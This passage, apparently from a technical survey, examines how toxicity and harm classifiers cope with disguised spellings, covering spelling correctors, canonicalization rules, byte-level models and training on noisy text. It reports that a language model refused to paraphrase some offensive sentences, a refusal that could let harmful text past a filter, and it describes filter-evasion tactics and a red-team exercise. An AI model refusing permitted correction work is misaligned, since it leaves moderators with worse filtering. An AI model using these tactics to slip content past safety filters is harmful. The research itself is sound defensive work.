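| Largest remaining gap with the filter | 0.15 | 0.26 |

This was close to a best case, because Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano built the list from the toxic words in the same 24 comments. In real use, the filter would not repair an insult missing from its list. Every comment was toxic, so the test also couldn't show whether the filter would turn words in harmless comments into insults.

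Perspective itself later improved. *NoisyHate* lists four altered comments whose scores had fallen to between 0.07 and 0.27 in earlier studies. In 2022, Perspective scored them between 0.55 and 0.88, so a corrector had much less of the lost score to restore.

A fixed list can't choose between two plausible corrections. "Stupd", for example, is one edit from both "stupid" and "stud". *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses the surrounding words to decide. Its corrector treats any word outside its vocabulary as an error and finds the vocabulary words the fewest edits away. It then picks the one whose embedding is closest to some weighted combination of the neighbouring words' embeddings, with the nearest neighbours weighted most heavily. If "stubborn" is nearby, "stupid" fits better than "stud".

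Gong and colleagues misspelled the most toxic word in each of 2,380 comments, which lowered Perspective's scores by 32%. On Perspective comments altered this way, their corrector restored the right word 84.0% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the best of three ordinary spelling correctors.

They then tested 571 tweets that contained users' own misspellings. A neural network trained on other tweets sorted them into racist, sexist and neither.

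| Corrector | Racist tweets caught | Share of "racist" verdicts that were right | Macro F1, all three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 63.0% | 0.727 |
| Gong and colleagues' | 68.1% | 64.0% | 0.737 |
| Google's spell checker | 70.2% | 56.9% | 0.727 |
| PyEnchant | 61.7% | 63.0% | 0.727 |
| Ekphrasis | 61.7% | 63.0% | 0.727 |

The gains were tiny. The percentages suggest a total of 47 racist tweets, of which the classifier would have caught 29 without correction and 32 with the new corrector. Google's spell checker would have raised the number caught to 33, but also increased the number of tweets wrongly labelled racist from 17 to 25. For sexist tweets, the new corrector lowered the share caught from 77.5% to 76.7%.

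The gains may be small partly because many of these misspellings didn't affect the verdict. In the Perspective test, every error was in the most toxic word, so each successful repair mattered.

### Ordinary spelling correctors on real respellings

The 2023 version of *NoisyHate* tested four spelling correctors on toxic sentences containing respellings that people had used online. The table shows how often each corrector restored the clean version.

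| Corrector | Repeated letters | Missing letters | Special characters | Mixed capitals | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search suggestions | 69.8% | 75.1% | 32.2% | 93.4% | 75.5% |
| pyspellchecker | 54.4% | 48.0% | 80.9% | 94.8% | 72.8% |
| Bing | 40.6% | 53.3% | 42.6% | 94.3% | 63.3% |
| NeuSpell | 29.4% | 55.0% | 44.8% | 86.7% | 58.3% |

The simple word-frequency program pyspellchecker repaired special characters far better than the others, possibly because it always returns its best guess, while the others leave a word unchanged when confidence is low. Always guessing would be risky on harmless text, where many unfamiliar words are names.

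The overall figures overstate how well all four correctors work. The scoring ignored capitals, so a program that did nothing would have scored 100% on words with mixed capitals. The correctors must therefore have failed in that column by changing words that were already spelled correctly.

The study didn't rerun the classifiers on the corrected sentences. If a corrector restored a random 75.5% of the sentences and left the rest unchanged, Perspective's catch rate would rise from 67.2% to about 78% (0.755 × 81.4 + 0.245 × 67.2), still below its 81.4% on clean spelling. The real gain could be smaller, because Perspective may already be unaffected by capitals, and a wrong correction can hide an insult it would otherwise have caught.

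### Meta's Adversarial Text Normalizer

Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, describe a canonicalization program developed at Meta. It has three sets of rules:

- **Inserted characters.** The program counts the punctuation marks inside each word. If there are only a few, or the word looks like a web address, it leaves the word alone. Otherwise it removes the marks and joins the separated letters.
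- **Replaced characters.** A table maps decorative and foreign look-alike characters to ordinary letters.
- **Masked words.** The program has a list of toxic words that users often mask with punctuation. It restores a word if the first letter, last letter and length match.

Bitton and colleagues tested correcting the text first with five hate speech classifiers on 4,120 texts. The classifiers had already been trained on examples people wrote to fool earlier versions. The table shows their average score out of 100.

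| Change to the text | Without normalizer | With normalizer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Invisible characters | 46.5 | 74.3 |
| Decorative fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 |
| Look-alike Unicode characters | 55.5 | 73.5 |
| Inserted punctuation | 48.5 | 57.9 |
| Inserted spaces | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Keyboard symbols for letters | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Split words | 57.2 | 57.5 |
| Typing errors | 59.6 | 59.6 |

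The normalizer almost completely reversed unmistakable changes, such as an invisible character inserted into an English word. It can safely delete that character, which has hardly any ordinary use there. But spaces and exclamation marks have many ordinary uses, so the normalizer would have to examine the surrounding words to decide whether one belongs. Bitton and colleagues avoided rules that needed this context because such rules would have made the normalizer too slow.

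They also asked members of a cybersecurity team to write hateful texts that would get past the system. The participants relied on their own experience in the first half of the session and could read the normalizer's code in the second. The normalizer raised the classifiers' average score on the resulting 98 texts only from 39.5 to 41.3.

Those scores make the benefit look smaller than it was. They are consistent with macro F1, which can't exceed 50 on a set where every text is hateful, because the harmless class always scores 0. If they are macro F1, the classifiers caught an average of about 65 of the 98 texts without the normalizer and 69 with it. Many of the texts used keyboard symbols or misspellings, which the normalizer couldn't repair. People who study a fixed set of rules can choose changes that the rules don't cover.

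### Baszta's canonicalization test

*Baszta* provides the most detailed recent test. Its classifier scores Polish text separately for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. A program first cleans the text by replacing Greek and Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters, rejoining spaced-out words, shortening runs of repeated letters and turning digits used as letters back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and ordinary numbers unchanged.

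The developers altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and classified each version with and without canonicalization. On the clean prompts, macro F1 across the five categories was 0.496. The classifier makes five yes-or-no decisions per prompt, and the last two columns show how many of these differed from the decisions on the clean text.

| Change to the text | Macro F1, uncorrected | Macro F1, corrected | Decisions changed, uncorrected | Decisions changed, corrected |
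|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several changes combined | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Canonicalization recovered about three-quarters of the average loss in macro F1. It recovered all of the loss from look-alike letters and 90% of the loss from repeated letters, which had caused the largest loss. It recovered only 54% when several changes were combined, perhaps because one change can stop a rule from matching another.

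The program leaves missing accents alone because a Polish word without its accents can have several possible originals, and because removing accents lowered the classifier's score by only 0.010.

Macro F1 is unstable on this test set because some categories are small. Only four of the 520 prompts are vulgar, so catching two of them instead of one, with no false alarms, would raise macro F1 by 0.05. The share of changed decisions is steadier because it is calculated over 2,600 decisions. The number of changed decisions fell from about 226 to 78.

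The low score on clean text comes partly from the choice of thresholds. With thresholds chosen for these 520 prompts, the classifier scored 0.700 but flagged every harmless text in another test set. The developers therefore used thresholds fitted to a more balanced collection, where the false-positive rate on unaltered text was 5.5%. The 520 prompts include no harmless ones, so the canonicalization test can't show whether the rules cause false positives.

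The developers also warn that the test is "a partly closed loop", because they wrote both the alterations and the rules that reverse them, and the classifier had been trained on three of the six kinds of change. The results show that the program can undo familiar changes, but not how well it would work against a writer looking for gaps in the rules.

### A leaked test set

PL-Guard, the Polish benchmark with clean and noisy versions of the same texts, would have been an ideal independent test for Baszta if most of those texts had not been in Baszta's training data. The developers compared that data with every benchmark they planned to use and found that it contained 899 of PL-Guard's 900 clean texts and 765 of the 900 altered ones. Someone had added both sets as ordinary training sources.

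Without this check, the classifier would have looked almost perfect. It had an F1 of 0.997 for detecting unsafe PL-Guard texts, flagged 1.0% of the safe ones and did no worse on the noisy versions. The developers attribute these results to memorisation and exclude them from their evaluation. Testing a classifier on noisy texts it has memorised could make any corrector look useless, because the noise would cause no errors for the corrector to fix.

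The audit found none of the 520 prompts from the canonicalization test in the training data. Apart from differences in capitalization and extra spaces, it checked only for exact matches, so it could have missed slightly altered copies. The developers had also written some artificial training examples in the style of those prompts, which may have made the test easier.

### Does correction damage clean text?

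As with OCR correction, the damage a corrector does to clean text can outweigh its benefit on noisy text. *The Signal in the Noise* (Hassan, Wong and Woh, 2026) measured both effects with a corrector for biomedical abstracts. The researchers trained a classifier on clean text to sort abstracts by topic (prevention, treatment or epidemiology) and ran it under four conditions on 10,000 examples.

| Input | Macro F1 |
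|---|---|
| Clean text | 0.7732 |
| Text with simulated scanning errors | 0.7654 |
| Noisy text after correction | 0.7717 |
| Clean text after correction | 0.7721 |

Correction recovered about 80% of the loss from noise and cost 0.0011 on clean text. If these differences applied to individual texts, correcting everything would pay off only when more than about 15% of the texts were noisy:

0.0063 × noisy share > 0.0011 × clean share

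The corrector does little damage because it changes a word only when the evidence is strong. It considers replacements up to two edits away and scores them by how common they are and how well they fit the words on either side. The best replacement must beat the original by a set margin, which is larger if the original is in the vocabulary. The corrector never changes words of three letters or fewer, and it protects abbreviations and strings that look like scientific identifiers. It also records every decision so people can check it.

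On 2,104 hand-checked words, the corrector fixed 94.61% of the errors and made no harmful changes to words that were already right. Its benefit to the classifier is less certain. The gain in macro F1 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.0001 to 0.0122, so the true gain could be close to zero.

This four-part test would suit a harm classifier if it reported missed harmful texts and false alarms separately. The scores don't apply to harm classifiers, because the classifier tested used weighted word counts to identify topics, and its labels came from keywords instead of human judgement. The simulated noise was also mild, with about a 5% chance of an error in a nine-letter word. Hassan and colleagues found no clear improvement when they corrected 103 real abstracts for BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

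The corrector's conservative rules would also make it weaker against disguised spelling. A rule that leaves a gene name such as "IL-6" unchanged could do the same for an insult that mixes letters and digits, and many slurs and threats contain very short words. Hassan and colleagues assume that a harmful change is worse than a missed error. That is reasonable for drug names, but a safety filter may miss a disguised threat that is left uncorrected.

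### When correction changes the meaning

The most direct danger is that a corrector replaces the word that signals harm with a harmless one. In a tweet labelled sexist, Gong and colleagues' corrector changed "kys", an abbreviation that tells someone to kill themselves, to "keys", and the harm classifier then misclassified the tweet. Ekphrasis, another corrector, changed "ahte groups" to "ate groups" instead of "hate groups". Gong and colleagues had added common slang from the training tweets to their vocabulary, but such a list goes out of date quickly. They give individual examples but don't count how many classification errors these changes caused.

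The opposite mistake turns a harmless word into an insult. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that restores Chinese insults disguised as similar-sounding words. It compares the pronunciation of every part of a sentence with a list of insults. This finds many disguised insults but also matches many innocent words. For example, the ordinary word for "clean" sounds similar to a word for "troll".

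The system removes false matches by using a language model to compare the probability of the whole sentence with each version of the word. It makes the replacement that raises the probability most, then recalculates the probabilities for the remaining replacements, because each change alters the context. Comparing whole sentences matters because many language models predict each word only from the words before it, and the clue to the right word may come afterwards. "The room is clean" is far more probable than "The room is troll", so the system keeps "clean".

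Even a good context check can do more harm than good if disguises are rare. Suppose a word appears in 10,000 comments, and in ten of them it is a disguised insult. A system that judges 99% of both the disguised and the harmless uses correctly would restore about ten insults and wrongly turn about 100 harmless uses into insults. Ma and colleagues measured how accurately their system restored words, but not how many extra harmless comments a filter would flag.

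A spelling corrector could also turn a person's name into a swear word if its vocabulary lacked the name. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, PyEnchant made the reverse change, replacing a misspelled swear word with the surname "Fuchs", which is only two edits from the correctly spelled swear word. Meta's normalizer carries a related risk when it restores masked words, since people also mask swear words for innocent reasons. None of the studies described here measured how often either problem causes a harm classifier to flag harmless text.

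Correction can also remove meaning that a writer conveyed through unusual spelling. Some respellings in *NoisyHate* capitalize an insult inside an ordinary word, as in "democRATs". Converting the text to lower case restores the ordinary word and removes the insult.

Correction could also erase dialect. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (2025) reports that language models used as correctors often replace historical spellings with modern ones, and they could similarly replace dialect spellings with standard ones. This might reduce false alarms from classifiers that associate a dialect with toxicity, but it could also remove signs that a speaker is using a reclaimed slur among friends. None of these studies measured the effect on a harm classifier's output.

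### Correctors that refuse or soften

A language model can use more context than a spelling program, but its safety training may interfere with the correction. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), researchers asked a model to paraphrase sentences containing slurs and other offensive terms, without telling it to tone anything down. It sometimes refused to paraphrase the extremely offensive ones and returned a warning instead.

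If the model refused to correct a message and the system passed that refusal to the classifier in place of the original text, the classifier would probably judge the refusal harmless. The worst messages would then be the most likely to get through. The system could avoid this by checking for refusals and classifying the original text instead.

Softening is harder to detect because the output still looks like a correction. If a model replaced a misspelled insult with a milder word, the classifier would receive fluent text with less evidence of harm. A program could compare the two versions and reject large changes, but replacing one short word might be too small a change to reject.

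*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds of rewriting. In one task, language models had to restore harmless sentences that a program had respelled. All the models struggled without examples, and five examples helped only a little. Further training improved the open models most, and GPT-4.1 did best overall. In another task, the models had to restore a toxic sentence and also remove its toxicity, which a corrector placed before a filter must not do.

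Lee and colleagues used Perspective to measure how much toxicity remained in the rewritten sentences from the second task. Neither task measures whether a model restores an insult faithfully, so the effect of refusals and softening on a harm filter's miss rate is still unknown.

### Added delay

Correcting text before it reaches a harm classifier adds delay, the only drawback of this step that researchers have measured. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano's repair filter nearly doubled the time needed to score a comment, though part of the increase came from calling a second web service. Bitton and colleagues' normalizer processed about 77 texts a second on one server. At Perspective's peak of 500 million requests a day, or about 5,800 a second, a service would need around 75 such servers just to normalize text, even if requests arrived at a steady rate.

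A language-model corrector would usually take much longer, because it has to write out the whole text one token at a time before the classifier can start. Ma and colleagues avoid this by using the model only to score possible replacements. But their system rescores the remaining candidates after each change, so a sentence with many possible insults takes disproportionately long.

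## Do models that read characters or bytes avoid the problem?

Models that read characters or bytes usually lose less accuracy on misspelled text than subword models do, but they still lose some. In the main test on toxic comments, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (*A New Generation of Perspective API*, 2022) found that their byte-level classifier beat three others at every level of altered spelling, but all four got worse as the alterations increased.

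### Three ways to read text without subwords

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, and a character from another script usually takes two or three. A byte-level model looks up an embedding for each byte instead of each subword token.

| Word | Bytes |
|---|---|
| doctor | 100, 111, 99, 116, 111, 114 |
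| doctro | 100, 111, 99, 116, 114, 111 |

A byte-level model reads "doctor" as six numbers. Swapping the last two letters changes two of them, but it removes the token for "doctor" from a subword model's input. If noise replaces 10% of letters, 90% of a byte-level model's input is still correct, but only 53% of six-letter words are intact.

Character-level models work the same way, with one number per character. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compares one such model, CANINE, with three subword models, all trained in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning. With 10% of characters replaced at random, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%. With 10% of words deleted instead, all four kept 85% to 90%. CANINE's advantage was therefore specific to damaged letters, which points to the tokenizer as the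 cause.

A third kind of model processes an image of the text as it would appear on a screen. Characters that look the same then produce nearly the same input even if their codes differ, and invisible characters disappear. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) tested such a model on classifying noisy sentences as positive or negative. Its accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points, compared with 60 for an ordinary language model. A fall of 60 points leaves at most 40% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, so the ordinary model probably often failed to give either label.

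### Longer sequences and learned grouping

The main drawback of using bytes is that they make the input longer. *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) introduced byte-level versions of mT5, Google's multilingual subword model. In the training text, a subword token covered 4.1 bytes on average. A standard language model compares every position with every other, so an input four times as long needs about 16 times as many comparisons.

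The total slowdown was smaller, because those comparisons are only part of the work. ByT5 took 6.4 to 9.5 times as long as mT5 to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Xue and colleagues call this close to a worst case, because the input is fairly long and the output is a single label. A safety filter also reads a fairly long input and outputs a single label. The slowdown also varies by language, since a token covered 2.5 bytes in Maltese and 9.0 in Khmer.

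Models can reduce this cost by grouping characters before most of the processing. Tay, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Charformer*, describe a model that learns the groups during training:

1. At each letter, the model considers blocks of one to four letters. For the "t" in "doctor", these are "t", "ct", "tor" and "doct".
2. It scores each block and converts the scores into weights that add up to one.
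3. It represents the letter by the weighted average of the blocks' embeddings.
4. It averages neighbouring positions, for example in pairs, which halves the length of the sequence.

In "doctro", only one of the four blocks at the "t" has changed, from "tor" to "tro". An earlier step mixes each letter with its neighbours so that letter order matters. This mixing spreads a little of the damage to the other blocks.

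Newer models draw boundaries between groups of bytes instead of averaging several options. *KazByte* (2026) explains that in one of them, the Byte Latent Transformer, a small model predicts each byte from the ones before it, and a new group starts wherever the prediction is too uncertain. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) presents H-Net, which learns its boundaries together with the rest of the network. Its groups average 4.5 to 5 bytes, about the length of a subword token, so the largest part of the network has no more units to process than in an ordinary model.

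Grouping characters or bytes may bring back some of the original problem. A misspelling makes the next letter harder to predict, so it could create extra boundaries between groups and split a familiar word.

### The byte-level Perspective model

Tay and colleagues tested Charformer on detecting toxic comments. It correctly classified 83.0% of one collection and 92.7% of another, compared with 81.2% and 91.5% for a subword model. These were ordinary comments, so the small gains are weak evidence of how Charformer would handle heavily altered text.

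Lees and colleagues then turned Charformer into a multilingual toxicity filter with 102 million parameters. They first trained it on web pages and a collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages, then on 38 million examples labelled for toxicity. They compared it with three classifiers:

- the version of Perspective in use before this work
- a BERT model with 235 million parameters, first trained on the same collection of comments, with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens built from it
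- the smallest mT5, with 148 million parameters, first trained only on web pages

The test used English news comments. A program replaced letters with randomly chosen alternatives that people could still recognise, and the probability of replacing each letter ranged from 0% to 50% in steps of 10 points. The alternatives came from a handmade list, which also allowed the program to mask or drop vowels. None of the classifiers received extra training on the altered text.

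On unaltered comments, all four models had a similar AUC. The byte-level model had the highest AUC at every other rate of alteration. The paper plots the declines without listing their values, but it gives figures for a follow-up in which two of the models were trained on comments altered at the 30% rate. The byte-level model scored 86.0 out of 100, matching its performance on clean text. The mT5 model reached 84.5, still 2.1 points below its own clean score.

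The byte-level model's lead over mT5 may come partly from the comments in its first round of training, some of which probably contained real respellings. Those comments can't explain its lead over the BERT model, which had trained on the same collection. The test is also a limited measure of safety, because AUC can hide large losses at a strict threshold and random changes harm a filter less than changes to the words that matter most. Lees and colleagues say they didn't design the alterations to be realistic.

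Reading bytes didn't help everywhere. On romanized Hindi, the byte-level filter had an AUC of 0.954, below the small mT5's 0.962. On hateful messages containing emoji, where both models had further training, the byte-level filter had 90.0% accuracy and mT5 had 86.0%.

### From launch to shutdown

In December 2021, Perspective began using a larger version of the byte-level model, with 268 million parameters, for ten newly added languages, including Arabic, Polish and a romanized mix of Hindi and English. Its median delay was about 200 milliseconds. In load tests, the smaller version handled 1,000 requests a second on one chip with a median delay of 45 milliseconds, so learned grouping had made byte input fast enough for a live service.

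English and six other languages stayed on older models at launch, so *NoisyHate*'s 2022 scores for Perspective may not measure the byte-level model's performance.

Perspective is still running in early December 2026 but will shut down at the end of the month. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February and will not help users move to another service. Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Lees and colleagues offered their trained model through Perspective, so outside researchers will lose access to it unless Jigsaw releases the model.

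### What access to letters leaves unsolved

A byte-level model receives every letter, but it still has to learn which spellings mean the same thing. The ByT5 experiments show how much accuracy depends on the kind of change made to the text. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy each model lost when judging whether one sentence follows from another. Neither model had trained on noisy text for this task.

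| Change to the text | mT5 | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of characters deleted | 18.3 | 11.4 |
| Some characters repeated | 12.3 | 5.9 |
| All capitals | 8.1 | 1.7 |
| Random capitals | 19.2 | 5.9 |
| All capitals, with spaces between letters | 34.4 | 24.4 |

Nothing in the byte values connects "a" (97) with "A" (65). ByT5 probably handled capitals well because web pages contain many words in both upper and lower case. Few pages put spaces between all the letters, and ByT5 lost 24.4 points on text written that way, even though every letter was present. The loss shrank to 8.7 points when its training included such text.

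Look-alike characters cause the same difficulty. The Latin "a" is byte 97, while the Cyrillic letter that looks identical is the byte pair 208, 176. A byte-level model has no information about their shapes, so it can learn that they are interchangeable only from examples. An image-based model avoids this problem, but it would not have that advantage with sound-alike spellings, which look different from the original word.

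Altıntaş and colleagues included a byte-level model among their 14 otherwise identical language models. The table shows how much of its accuracy on clean text each model lost on easy questions, as a share.

| Tokenizer | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Decorative characters | Average over all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 10% | 18% | 51% | 17% |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 14% | 18% | 53% | 22% |
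| XGLM | 12% | 22% | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen3 | 16% | 23% | 57% | 26% |
| Average of all 14 | 15% | 21% | 53% | 24% |

The byte-level model did best on English spelling and grammar mistakes, losing only 4%, but it was close to average on English noise and on decorative characters. XGLM did far better on decorative characters because its tokenizer first converts them to ordinary ones, a form of canonicalization. The most robust model overall used TokenMonster, a subword tokenizer with an English-only vocabulary. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect it did well because it splits a word much the same way wherever the word appears. Consistent input may therefore matter as much as small units such as bytes.

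Reading characters did not visibly protect ELMo, one of the classifiers Kurita and colleagues tested in 2020. ELMo builds its representation of each word from the word's characters, but its detection of toxic Wikipedia comments fell about as far as that of BERT, which reads subwords.

Feeding single letters to a model trained on subwords can even make it worse, as Zhuo and colleagues found with correctly spelled maths problems.

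Byte-level models have their clearest advantage in tasks about spelling. The largest ByT5 converted single romanized words from South Asian languages into their native scripts with a character error rate of 9.6%, compared with 16.6% for mT5. A byte-level model might therefore be more useful for this conversion than for judging whether romanized text is safe.

### Newer models and current guards

Recent tests of byte-level models mostly use general language tasks. Hwang and colleagues report that H-Net, without special training on noise, was much more robust than a subword model at choosing the right ending for a noisy passage. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), from November, used the same kind of test and found a smaller difference. Its model averaged 29.00% across clean and altered text, compared with 27.73% for a standard design. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing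 among the four endings, so the gap doesn't mean much.

None of these newer studies tested a byte-level model on harmful text, and none of the current guard models described here is known to read bytes. Guard models usually split text the same way as the language model they are built on. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), Meta built Llama Guard 3 on Llama 3.1, Google built ShieldGemma on Gemma 2, and Alibaba built Qwen3Guard on Qwen3, all of which use subword tokens. Some simpler filters use characters, such as Hassan and Hossain's Bangla filter, which counts short character sequences.

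Developers could convert an existing model instead of training a new one. Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, converted a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using about 125 billion bytes of text. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 56.0 to 51.8. *Bolmo* (2025) reports a smaller loss for a 1-billion-parameter model, from 58.3 to 58.2 across its set of tests. But *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that the complexity of models with learned grouping makes them risky for large training runs.

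Starting with a small guard model could take less compute. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a compact classifier that performs competitively with guard models 23 to 90 times its size. A byte-level classifier that small might still be faster than today's large guards despite its longer input, but it would have to learn common respellings from its training data.

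## Does training on noisy text make filtering robust?

Training on noisy text usually recovers much of the accuracy that a classifier loses to similar noise, often with little loss of accuracy on clean text. When David and colleagues tested a probe on prompts with typing errors, this training cut the share of malicious prompts it missed from 14.6% to 6.2%. The training helps less when the filter encounters different noise from the kind it was trained on, and careless training can make a filter treat misspelling itself as a sign of harm.

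### Two training objectives

A classifier learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. *NAT* (Namysl, Behnke and Köhler, 2020) describes two ways to add noise to this process. In both, a program makes a corrupted copy *x* of a clean text *s* whose correct label is *y*.

The first method, data augmentation, adds the loss on the corrupted copy:

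total loss = L(*s*, *y*) + α × L(*x*, *y*)

L(*s*, *y*) is the ordinary loss on the clean text, and L(*x*, *y*) is the same loss on the corrupted copy, which keeps the original label. The number α sets how much the corrupted copy counts. If α is 0, training uses only the clean text, and if α is 1, both copies count equally.

The second method, stability training, uses the label only for the clean text. It then penalizes the classifier for giving different outputs for the two copies:

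total loss = L(*s*, *y*) + α × D(*s*, *x*)

D(*s*, *x*) = sum over all labels *k* of q(*k*|*s*) × ln(q(*k*|*s*) / q(*k*|*x*))

Here q(*k*|*s*) is the probability the classifier assigns to label *k* given *s*, q(*k*|*x*) is the same for *x*, and ln is the natural logarithm. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

Suppose a filter gives these probabilities for a harmful comment and its corrupted copy.

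| Label | Clean copy | Corrupted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Harmless | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The penalty is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.60) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.40) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226. The ordinary loss on the clean copy is −ln(0.90) = 0.105, so with α = 1 the total is about 0.33. Training can lower this total by moving the corrupted copy's probabilities towards 0.90 and 0.10, where the penalty is zero.

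The two methods differ most when the filter is wrong about the clean text. If it gives both copies a 0.20 chance of being harmful, the stability penalty is zero because the outputs agree. Data augmentation adds a second loss of −ln(0.20) = 1.61, which pushes the filter harder towards the correct label. Stability training can also penalize an improvement. If the filter gave the corrupted copy in the table a 0.99 chance of being harmful, the penalty would be 0.14, although 0.99 is closer to the correct label than 0.90.

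Both methods slow training because the classifier has to process two copies of each text, but they add no delay once the classifier is in use.

### What the two objectives gained

Namysl and colleagues tested both methods on finding names in text, where a model labels each word as part of the name of a person, place or organisation, or as none of these. They trained with uniform random errors at a rate of 10%, with insertions, deletions and substitutions equally likely. They tested on errors drawn from a real OCR program's confusion table and on lists of human misspellings. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for a model built on BERT.

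| Training | Clean text | OCR errors | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 90.91 | 68.23 | 65.65 |
| Data augmentation | 90.84 | 79.34 | 75.44 |
| Stability training | 90.95 | 78.22 | 73.46 |

Data augmentation recovered about half of the 22.7 points lost to OCR errors. Neither it nor the other method tested noticeably changed the score on clean text. The team left BERT unchanged and trained only a small network on its output, so training couldn't alter how BERT represented a damaged word.

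Training with any tested level of noise gave better results on noisy text than training with none, and the exact level mattered less. Error rates between 10% and 30% gave the best results. Values of α from 0.5 to 2 worked best, while a value of 5 lowered the score on clean text.

### Learned errors as training data

The same group's 2021 study, described earlier, trained a neural network on scanned sentences to imitate an OCR program's mistakes. While a name finder is being trained, this network makes a fresh corrupted copy of each labelled sentence to replace the randomly damaged one.

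To test this, Namysl and colleagues turned the sentences of a standard name-finding test into images and ran OCR on them. The table shows F1 scores for models trained on data augmented with different kinds of noise. The column headings give the share of words that the OCR program, Tesseract, got wrong.

| Training noise | Clean text | Tesseract 4, 3.5% wrong | Tesseract 4, 16.4% wrong | Tesseract 3, 22.7% wrong |
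|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 91.5 | 84.7 | 80.5 |
| Uniform random errors | 92.4 | 91.9 | 88.0 | 85.6 |
| Errors from a confusion table | 92.6 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 85.3 |
| Errors from the neural network | 92.8 | 92.4 | 89.4 | 85.4 |

On the noisier Tesseract 4 text, training on the neural network's errors scored 1.4 points higher than training on uniform random errors. Random errors had already added 3.3 points over training without noise, so about 70% of the total gain required no knowledge of how OCR fails. On Tesseract 3 text, the neural network's errors were no better than random ones, probably because the network had learned the mistakes of Tesseract 4. Noise modelled on one version of an OCR program may therefore not match the errors of another.

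The results in the last row come from a version of the network that corrupts each word separately. It can produce several errors within a word but can't produce linked errors across neighbouring words. A version that corrupts whole sentences scored slightly lower on the two noisier tests and often handled long sentences poorly.

In a second task, labelling words by part of speech, accuracy on the noisier Tesseract 4 text was 87.0% without noise in the training text, 92.1% with confusion-table errors and 93.7% with the neural network's errors.

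The team also retrained the name finder's underlying language model on the scanned sentences, which needed no labels. Combining this with uniform random errors raised F1 to 90.1 on the noisier Tesseract 4 text and 87.3 on Tesseract 3, both higher than in any row of the table. Developers could likewise include scanned text when they train a filter's underlying model.

These scores measure how well a model labels individual words, not how well it detects harm. A name finder has to get every name right, but a filter can often rely on other words in the text, so the gains for a filter could be smaller or larger.

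### An early denoising defence for toxic comments

Kurita and colleagues tried two ways to protect their toxicity classifiers, which are now outdated, against altered spellings. The simpler one was to alter the training comments in the same way as the test comments.

The other defence was a denoising autoencoder, a network that receives damaged words and learns to predict the originals from their letters and context. The team damaged 70% of the words in its training text, which came from web pages and comments. The toxicity classifier uses the network's internal representations rather than its corrected words, because these representations can preserve some uncertainty about what the writer meant.

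The table shows the share of toxic or offensive texts that each classifier caught after the alterations. "Averaged" means the team averaged both classifiers' probabilities.

| Classifier | Wikipedia, clean training | Wikipedia, altered training | Tweets, clean training | Tweets, altered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.4% | 76.5% | 34.2% | 44.6% |
| Denoising network | 59.7% | 73.3% | 38.8% | 59.6% |
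| Averaged | 72.5% | 79.9% | 40.4% | 60.4% |

Training on altered comments helped every classifier, but BERT recovered only about half of the detection rate it had lost to altered spelling. It had caught 91.4% of the toxic Wikipedia comments in their original spelling. The denoising network clearly outperformed BERT only on the tweets.

Part of BERT's gain came from flagging more comments. Its F1 and recall imply that the share of flagged comments that were toxic fell from about 59% to 51% on the altered text. That means roughly 73 false alarms for every 100 toxic comments, up from 42. BERT's AUC also rose from 0.901 to 0.940, so it also got better at separating toxic comments from harmless ones. On comments in their original spelling, the share of flags that were correct fell from about 55% to 51%.

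This test also favoured training on altered comments, because the same program altered the training and test comments using the same list of toxic words. A real writer may disguise words that aren't on the list. The denoising network doesn't need the list, but its developers still have to anticipate the kinds of alteration.

### Noise in Baszta's training

During training of the Polish classifier *Baszta*, a program altered the texts by changing accents, adding typos, replacing letters with digits and inserting look-alike characters. Its developers trained three underlying language models with and without these alterations, and the table shows each version's macro F1 on 520 harmful prompts.

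| Language model | Without alterations | With alterations |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, used in Baszta | 0.601 | 0.611 |
| Polish RoBERTa | 0.282 | 0.269 |
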